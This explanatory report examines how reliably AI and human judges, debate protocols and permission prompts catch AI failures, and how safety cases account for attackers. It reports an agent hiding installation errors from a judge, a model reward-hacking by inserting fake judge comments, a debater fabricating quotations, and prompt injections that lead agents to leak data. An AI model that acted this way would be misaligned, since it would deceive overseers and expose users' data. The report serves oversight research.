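Random errors average out only if they are independent. A company that replaces human judges with copies of an AI model can't assume independence. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly the copies' errors correlate, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The correlation was at least 0.94 for copies of a small model and about 0.7 for copies of stronger models. At 0.7, an unlimited number of judges reduces random error only as much as about 1.4 independent judges would. Mixing models from different families did not make the errors independent.

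### Judges who see only part of the work

A judge with no biases can still make systematic errors if she can't see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example where an AI agent installs software and a person judges it by reading the log. The agent can discard error messages, and a failed installation then leaves the same empty log as no attempt.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 2, a failure −5 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts fail. An attempt is worth −1.5 on average, so the agent should leave the computer alone. The judge thinks that an empty log hides a failure with probability p, so she gives it a grade of −5p. The agent's options then get these average grades:

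| What the agent does | True value | Average grade | If p = 0 | If p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no attempt | 0 | −5p | 0 | −5 |
| Tries, and shows any errors | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | −1.5 | 1 − 2.5p | 1 | −1.5 |

Hiding the errors gets the best grade for every p below 1. A more suspicious judge doesn't solve the problem, because such a judge also marks down an honest agent that did nothing. Even at p = 1, when hiding no longer helps, both kinds of attempt get a better grade than leaving the computer alone.

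One remedy is to model what the judge believes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* does this with a belief function, which gives the probability she assigns to each course of events that could have produced the log. Suppose the training software has the full record of what the agent did and is given a p of 10%. When the judge scores an empty log at −0.5, the software can calculate that she values no attempt at 0 and is allowing for a hidden failure worth −5. It can then compare 0 with −1.5 and train the agent to stop.

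In this small example, even a poor estimate of p leads to the right decision. Larger tasks need many such estimates, and her suspicion may vary with the circumstances. Even the original example has two probabilities, one for an empty log and one for a log that goes blank after a first step succeeds. The belief function is also a model of the human, so the earlier results about misspecification apply to it too.

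### Debate between AI systems

Another remedy is to have a second AI system point out what the judge has missed. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, which would make honesty the best strategy even when the debaters know far more than the judge.

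In May 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set out how a developer might build a safety case on this. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It works in a data centre with no outside connection, which the company resets after each run of perhaps 12 hours. The developer has to defend four claims:

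1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. When both sides play that well, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with an error rate of ε.

The fourth claim is partly arithmetic. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, its error rate ε is 1%, and successful sabotage would take 50 bad actions. Buhl and colleagues pessimistically assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. On that assumption, the agent is expected to take about ten bad actions, well short of 50. But if the judges have a blind spot that raises the true error rate to 5%, the expected number is 50, which is enough for sabotage to succeed.

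The second claim in the argument depends on the judges. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process, far too large to run, in which judges consider every argument and counterargument. A debate follows only one path through this tree, much as a single game of Go between strong players shows who is better without exploring every move. At best, therefore, debate gives the answer that the judges would reach after hearing everything, so if that answer is wrong, the trained system will be wrong too.

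Buhl and colleagues' safety case depends on an assumption they call "good human input". The judge in their design is an AI simulation of human judges, so the assumption has two parts. People must have limited systematic error about the truth, and the simulation must have limited systematic error about people's judgements. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training. They suggest checking people's verdicts in fields such as mathematics, where the truth is known, but note that good results there may not extend to other questions. They also note that nobody knows how much systematic error is acceptable, and they expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

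Debaters can also exploit the judge's errors, because they influence which questions reach her. Suppose a dishonest debater can break a false argument into steps in 100 different ways. In each version, its opponent finds the bad step, and the judge wrongly accepts that step 1% of the time. If her errors are random, the dishonest debater wins 1% of the time. But if they are systematic and the debater has learned what they are, it needs only one version that fools her. The probability that at least one such version exists is 63% if each independently has a 1% chance of being one. Her average accuracy on ordinary questions would not reveal this vulnerability.

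The other claims give little protection against a blind spot in human judgement. A system that plays the game better, as in the first claim, is also better at finding blind spots. The continued training in the third claim uses the same reward, so it would reinforce the error.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) is about a person deciding whether to accept one AI system's answer. Its guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates are 5% and 2%, the chance that a false claim survives one round is at most 7%. The developer has to supply both rates for each use. The second is an assumption about how the person will respond, which an experiment can test.

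### When nobody can find the flaw

A perfect judge can also reach the wrong verdict if neither debater can show her the mistake. In an obfuscated argument, a false conclusion follows from many plausible steps, and finding the flawed one would take more computation than either debater has. The honest debater may know that the argument is wrong but cannot say which step fails.

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) proposes a protocol whose scoring is meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy. One system, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each claim and doesn't have to find the exact flaw. The protocol works only when small changes in these probabilities don't change the final answer. Otherwise it gives no answer, which is safe but not useful.

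The protocol reduces what the judge needs from the debaters, but it does not address the judge's own systematic errors and may allow a new one. Buhl and colleagues note that a prover could use the same word with different meanings in different claims. A judge who sees only the last claim in the chain would find nothing wrong with it.

### What human judges do in practice

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer difficult questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, when debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't see, debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Many of the human judges' mistakes under consultancy came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that human judges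 did better than AI judges under every protocol tested. When debaters and judges had the same information, debate between AI systems brought AI judges little or no consistent benefit.

The hidden story makes the judge's problem easier in one respect, because the debaters can tell her things she doesn't know. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied the harder case of people who may already believe something false. They recruited 507 people and chose ten little-known scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Each chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

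| What the participants did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI adviser, assigned either answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate (majority votes, which the researchers calculated afterwards from individual answers) | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with confident answers counting more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains after debate are statistically significant, but they overstate how much debate helped. People who read a debate started with accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing, so merely confusing them into guessing would have raised it by almost nine points, more than half of the improvement. They also finished only about nine points ahead of people who had a single adviser.

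For training, it matters how many of the errors behind the remaining 42% error rate are shared between judges. Across the debate and group experiments, individuals were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would be right about 67% of the time, but the calculated majority votes were right 62.5% of the time. The gap is consistent with some shared error, but there were too few of these votes to be sure. Discussing the question after the debate did not help either.

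Carro and colleagues also found that confident judgements were more often right. Those held with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, although only 28% of judgements met this threshold. But the single adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate, so a system trained only on confident judgements could learn simply to make people confident.

AI judges, which the UK safety case would use to simulate people, were less predictable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Both probably started high because the facts were in their training data. When panels of identical AI judges discussed the question, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in panels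 of different models.

The debaters in this study argued for fixed statements that the researchers had written and experts had not checked. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore describe average performance, not how judges would cope with claims chosen to fool them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead makes the judge's task easier by having AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to a simple point that the judge can check. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

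### What a system learns from a judge's mistakes

Training gives a system thousands of chances to find a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker AI model as the judge. In their main comparison, between training with and without debate, they used the correct answers only to measure progress.

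Without debate, the model's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while its grades kept rising. A developer without the answer key would have seen only the grades. The model learned to insert comments in its solutions that appeared to come from the judge. After 30% of training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

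In the debate version, the same model also learned to critique its own solutions. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model no longer impersonated the judge. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the higher peak because developers who can't measure accuracy don't know when to stop training.

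Debate also let the critic exploit the judge. In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error in full. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge, although letting the solver reply undid much of the damage. They think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

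Oversight may become harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight games, including debate, in which success rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger. Carro and colleagues used human judges but did not train the debaters against them, while Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters against an AI judge. Neither experiment measured how accurately people judge a system that has had long practice at convincing them.

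## Do people who approve an AI agent's actions catch the dangerous ones?

Many developers have their AI agents ask the user for approval before each action, such as running a command, sending a file or spending money. This approval prompt protects the user only if she reads the request, understands what the action would do and refuses when it is dangerous.

Even an attentive person can find it hard to understand what she is being asked to approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so she cannot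 tell from the prompt that the file contains the rows she wanted to keep private. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a developer has to judge both what an operation will do and whether it fits the task she delegated.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this assumption with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and many of its permission prompts concern shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, including delete its files. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved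 it.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The car's bystander assumption had a 1% chance of failing, and a supervisor who caught 13.6% of those failures would reduce that term of the bound only to 0.86%.

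People may catch more dangerous actions at work. The testers were not using their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted, and some may have assumed that a test environment was harmless. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who approve quickly get through more.

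Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default on several of its plans. It does not say how many safe commands the testers or auto mode blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have a perfect catch rate. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, reports that the version it describes blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In the same post, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

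Few users seem to catch the dangerous actions. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this figure proves little on its own. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a supervisor who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Users are more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. That doesn't show how often they catch dangerous actions either, since a user may reject a plan simply because it is a bad way to do the job.

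By the off-switch game's calculation, the database agent would wait for a supervisor with a catch rate of 13.6% only if she blocked fewer than about 3% of the good deletions. In the usage data, Claude Code users reject about 3% of all permission prompts, so an agent that made the same calculation might see little reason to wait for them.

Many users also turn off some or all prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A catch rate counts only the actions that a person sees. If dangerous actions were spread evenly over all sessions and a quarter of sessions had no prompts, supervisors who catch 13.6% of the dangerous actions they see would stop only about 10% of all dangerous actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026)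 analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had not made clear what the command would do to the files.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison does not rely on an artificial test environment, but users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

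### What does a person add to an automated check?

A developer could use both safeguards and let an action go ahead only if the automated check and the person allow it. The counts from the tester study show how much this would have helped. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
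|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone let through 116 commands, or 11.0%. Both layers together would have let through 110, or 10.4%. If the layers had failed independently, they would have let through 9.5% (86.4% of 11.0%).

The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only 6 of the 116 that the check missed, or about 5%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. A number this low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, although the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands. The most likely explanation is that commands that look safe to an AI model tend to look safe to people too. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, suggests an attack that might well get past both. A software package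 includes instructions for the agent to download some files before it runs the tests, and the download tool steals the user's data.

These figures combine two separate tests. Nobody asked the testers to review only what the check had passed. In a real system with both layers, a supervisor might be more alert because she sees fewer prompts, or less alert because she trusts the check.

Who makes the final decision matters more. If the check sends suspicious actions to a person instead of blocking them, and people respond as the testers did, the system stops only the 137 commands that both the check and the person would block. The catch rate then falls from 89% to 13%.

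In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. In one version, an AI model sent ten actions to the user for a decision, including all seven that overreached, and users approved 46% of the overreaching actions. Claude Code avoids this problem for some of the worst actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, by requiring the user to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

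### Why people miss dangerous actions

Catch rates in other experiments were higher than in the tester study:

| Experiment | Reviewers | Requests they should have refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

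Reviewers who often see unsafe requests have a reason to look closely, which may explain some of the difference. But the requests were also very different. In Yan's study, 88% of the participants who approved every action let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which is hardly a serious failure of oversight. People can also do much worse when an agent misleads them. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), only 2.7% of 303 participants identified deception by an agent that an attacker had compromised.

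In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that several features of the supervisor's job make dangerous actions harder to catch. One is approval fatigue, in which people approve so many actions that they stop paying close attention to them. Users also have their own tasks to finish while they follow an agent that produces plans, explanations and results faster than they can read them. Over time, people who stop doing the work themselves may lose the skill they need to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as it takes over more of the work.

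The fall in the catch rate within a session supports the first explanation. But fatigue during the session can't account for most of the misses, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought habits from earlier work, failed to understand the commands or not cared what happened in a test environment. A single session can't show a loss of skill over months. Mitchell and colleagues base that explanation mainly on research into other uses of AI and older kinds of automation. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk for people who supervise agents, but its effect on their catch rate hasn't been measured.

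General carelessness is not a good explanation either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Many developers apparently check the finished code but pay less attention to what the agent does along the way, even though a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

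Some 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The survey relies on developers' own accounts of their behaviour and can't establish causation.

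Careless approvals may also affect later versions of an agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, training can reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The agent then learns from the supervisor's systematic errors. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure this risk.

### Can better design restore oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues think bad approval prompts are part of the reason people miss dangerous actions. They suggest that an agent should finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review, and that users should sometimes have to record their own view before they see the agent's. But they think better tools are not enough, because explanations still require attention and no interface can stop a company from making one person approve actions all day. They also want employers to schedule breaks, move people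 between tasks and plant known errors to check whether supervisors still catch them.

Hossain and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that interface design affects whether people catch unsafe requests. They gave each of 80 volunteers one of four interfaces and asked them to decide whether to approve each of 12 requests, six of which were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
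|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The catch rate rose from 45% with the first interface to 76% with the last. In the invoice example, the last interface shows the reviewer that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The final change, which only reorganised that information, reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

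The better interface also takes twice as long to use as the ordinary prompt. At 100 prompts a day, a user would spend about 55 minutes on approvals instead of 27, and an experiment with 12 decisions can't show whether she would keep reading at that volume. Every summary in the experiment was correct, but when Hossain and colleagues tested the software that has to produce the summaries, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If reviewers approved everything the software missed, their catch rate would fall from 76% to about 68%.

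Other redesigns have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that helped 12 participants find an agent's errors faster, but Hossain and colleagues note that it also increased false confidence. In another version of Yan's experiment, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than participants who decided on every action separately.

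The weaker protection came mostly from the participants' own decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them, and they then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% for participants without rules. Yan's experiment can't isolate the reason, but people who had just written rules may have felt that the risk was already under control.

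Reducing the number of prompts therefore doesn't reliably make people more careful. A sandbox, which confines an agent to a restricted part of a computer, reduces prompts because the agent can act freely inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Even if having fewer prompts kept people as alert as the testers were early in a session, they would still miss about five in six dangerous commands. A sandbox mainly helps by limiting the damage when nobody is paying attention, provided someone has configured it correctly.

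People could also approve a plan instead of every step, which makes sense because they often reject plans. But the agent may depart from the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. A system that relies on approved plans therefore needs something else to check that the agent follows them.

Human review can still help where the stakes justify the time. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a human reviewer who refused a harmful change that an AI agent had proposed.

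### What EU law expects of overseers

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Many uses of a coding agent probably fall outside these rules, but the rules depend on the same assumption about supervisors.

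Article 14 sets no minimum share of dangerous actions that overseers must catch. A provider could give overseers good information and a working stop button, and they might still rarely intervene. The requirement that people be able to oversee the system "effectively" may demand more than that, but the article does not define how to measure effectiveness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, also finds that the law divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that making overseers aware of automation bias will be enough, although knowing about security incidents differs from knowing about one's own bias.

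The law is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If two people each caught 13.6% of errors independently, together they would catch about 25%, and less if they tended to miss the same errors.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note updated that October,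 the standards bodies had by then published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

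## Can a safety argument rest on how attackers will behave?

Unlike inattentive supervisors, who miss dangerous actions by accident, attackers look for actions that will get through. A developer who wants a guarantee against attackers can prepare for the worst they could do, or assume some limit to their skill or patience. Airport police faced this choice before AI companies did, and researchers have tested some of these assumptions on hundreds of people.

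### Why an optimal patrol plan can fail

A security game is a mathematical model of guards and attackers. The defender commits to a patrol plan, which sets how often guards will be at each target. The attackers study the plan and choose a target without knowing where the guards will be on the day. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game because one side commits first and the other responds. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling its security staff with software that solves such games.

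Suppose a defender has one guard and two doors. If attackers raid door A while it is unguarded, she loses 10 and they gain 3. If they raid door B while it is unguarded, she loses 1 and they gain 2. If the guard is at the door they choose, neither side gains or loses anything. When the guard spends 60% of the time at A, the attackers expect to gain 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 at A and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 at B. With slightly more time at A, door B becomes the better choice, so perfect attackers always raid B and the defender loses about 0.6 on average, which is less than she would lose to them under any other plan.

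The two doors are almost equally good for the attackers but very different for the defender. Attackers who misjudge the odds very slightly may raid A instead, in which case she loses an average of 4. If more than one attacker in eleven does so, she would be better off with a worst-case plan, which keeps the guard at A 91% of the time and gives her a loss of 0.91 whichever door they choose. This problem can't arise in a zero-sum game, where each side's gain is the other's loss, because any mistake by the attackers then helps the defender.

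Two compromises are common. In a quantal-response plan, the defender estimates the attackers' rationality parameter β and chooses the plan with the lowest average loss against attackers with that level of rationality. A graduated robust plan limits the damage from attackers' mistakes, for example by requiring that a mistake never hurts the defender more than it hurts the attackers. The defender doesn't need to estimate how likely each mistake is.

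| Plan | Time the guard spends at A | Average loss if attackers choose A | Average loss if attackers choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal against perfect attackers | 60% | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| Quantal response, β = 10 | 70% | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| Graduated robust | 81% | 1.9 | 0.81 |
| Worst case | 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Quantal response, β = 1 | 98% | 0.2 | 0.98 |

The quantal-response plan changes a great deal with β. If the defender assumes a β of 10 and the true value is 1, she loses 1.57 on average, compared with 0.88 under the right plan. The opposite mistake raises her average loss by less, from 0.72 to 0.98. In this example, it is safer to underestimate how rational the attackers are.

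### Experiments with human attackers

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested such plans with a game modelled on the Los Angeles airport, with three guards and eight doors, one for each terminal. In total, 218 people played 2,960 games, earning or losing 15 cents for each point. They knew the reward and penalty at every door. Before choosing one, they saw 0, 5 or 20 rounds of the guards' movements, or the exact probability of a guard at each door.

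With one set of payoffs, the optimal plan should have earned the defender 0.39 points per game against people who knew the exact probabilities. It lost 2.19 instead, because only 12.5% of them chose the door the theory predicted. A worst-case plan would have lost at most 1.63 on average, whatever they chose. The most successful robust plan lost 0.33. It allowed for attackers who choose any door within 2.5 points of the best one, and for people's tendency to assume that guards are evenly spread. Its designers had expected a loss of at most 0.30 if attackers behaved as assumed, which 95% of the players did.

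This comparison favours robust plans, because Pita and colleagues chose three of their four sets of payoffs so that small mistakes by attackers would hurt the defender. Even so, in one of those three, the optimal plan did significantly better than every other plan when people knew the exact probabilities. A robust plan with a different setting did slightly better in a follow-up test, but the researchers tried that setting only after seeing the first results.

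*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a defender should model attackers' mistakes or only limit the damage from them. It compared a quantal-response plan, which models the mistakes, with a graduated robust plan, which limits the damage, using 363 online workers. Over 100 new sets of payoffs, the robust plan did significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in 6. The quantal-response model failed to match people's choices in 83 of the 100. When the researchers fitted β separately to 15 of the games, the estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, and the model still didn't match the choices in any of them.

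A better model reversed this result. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the noise but dropped the assumption that people calculate expected value. In their model, people add up the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty, giving the most weight to the chance of meeting a guard. This model matched the choices in 51% of the earlier games, compared with 8% for the original model. The researchers then tested a plan based on the new model against the graduated robust plan in 22 games with each group of players.

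| Attackers | New model's plan significantly better | No significant difference | Robust plan significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, after refitting the model | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The model was first fitted to the choices of online workers in games with eight targets. Its advantage shrank when either the people or the game changed, and recovered when Nguyen and colleagues refitted it to the larger game. The 27 experts were current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. Their β was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers, so they were somewhat more rational but still far from perfectly rational. Against these experts, the new model's plan did better than the plan for perfectly rational attackers in all 22 games,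 and significantly better in 19.

A defender should therefore model attackers if it has plenty of data on similar ones, and is probably safer with a robust plan if it doesn't. Most defenders have little data on the attackers they fear most. People in these experiments also chose one target per game for small sums of money, whereas real attackers can try again. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises existing models for ignoring how attackers adapt after a success or a failure. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) studies computer networks, where a defender may try to mislead attackers, and examines whether a quantal-response plan still helps when the defender's model of their decisions is wrong.

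Of these plans, only the worst-case plan has a guarantee that doesn't depend on how attackers choose. The defender can calculate this guarantee because an airport's terminals are known and the guards' effect at each one is clear.

### Making an attack take too long

Nobody can list all the ways to misuse a chatbot, so a developer can't calculate a worst-case plan like the airport's. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, argue instead that safeguards can make an attack take longer than most attackers will tolerate. Their example concerns novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who want to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help. The developer has to show that the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above a set limit. The argument has four steps:

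1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the help an attacker would need.
2. A red team, whose members the developer pays to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain useful answers. The developer records how long each member takes and adds time for the account bans that a real attacker would face.
3. Experts estimate a time-cost curve, which gives an attacker's chance of success for each amount of time spent. The developer then stretches the curve using the red team's results. If a novice would have had a 10% chance after 4 weeks with an unprotected assistant, and the safeguards add 8 weeks of work, the novice now has that chance after 12 weeks.
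4. Experts estimate a willingness-to-pay distribution, which describes how long attackers will keep trying.

The expected harm per year is then

a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the time-cost curve and f(t) is the willingness-to-pay distribution. The integral is the average chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. The developer calculates this harm with the protected assistant and subtracts the harm expected if the assistant did not exist. The difference is the assistant's uplift, meaning the harm it adds.

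The argument depends on many response assumptions:

- Red-team members are, on average, more competent than individual novices. They also have at least equal resources and a strong incentive to succeed.
- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are independent and evenly spread over the year.
- The assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
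- Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but take longer over them.
- Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.
- If somebody publishes a way around the safeguards, this doesn't change how many people attempt an attack or when.
- The developer notices a growing risk and corrects it within a month.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the modelling assumptions are false, but think developers can make all of them conservative. For example, developers can give the red team more information about the safeguards than a novice would have. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

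The first assumption is reasonable for individuals, since the developer can hire skilled people and pay them well. It is less reassuring about large groups. Suppose each of 20 red-team members has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, and each of 10,000 novices has a 0.1% chance. The red team has an 88% chance of finding the flaw, but at least one novice is almost certain to find it and may tell the others. The attempts would then no longer be independent, because one discovery would make the rest easier.

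For this reason, the safety case requires the red team to keep working after launch and to watch for methods that other people publish. Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst outcome, in which every safeguard fails at once. With their example values, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, so a developer who reacts within one month has time to fix the problem or restrict access.

The month is an arbitrary placeholder, and it has to cover both noticing and repairing the failure. The three months depend on how long an attack takes. Clymer and colleagues point out that a month would be too slow if an unprotected assistant could help somebody cause large-scale harm within days. News of the failure could also attract people who would not otherwise have tried an attack, but the simulation assumes it won't.

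### How patient are attackers?

The result depends heavily on how long people keep trying. Suppose attackers' patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m weeks, so the share still willing to continue after t weeks is exp(−t/m). For simplicity, suppose also that everyone who spends the necessary time succeeds. The safeguards lengthen the task from 4 weeks to 12.

| Mean patience | Willing to spend 4 weeks | Willing to spend 12 weeks | Reduction |
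|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 37% | 5% | 7.4 times |
| 8 weeks | 61% | 22% | 2.7 times |

If the developer assumes a mean of 4 weeks and the true mean is 8, more than four times as many attackers succeed as the safety case predicts. The error would be just as large even if the red team had measured the 12 weeks perfectly.

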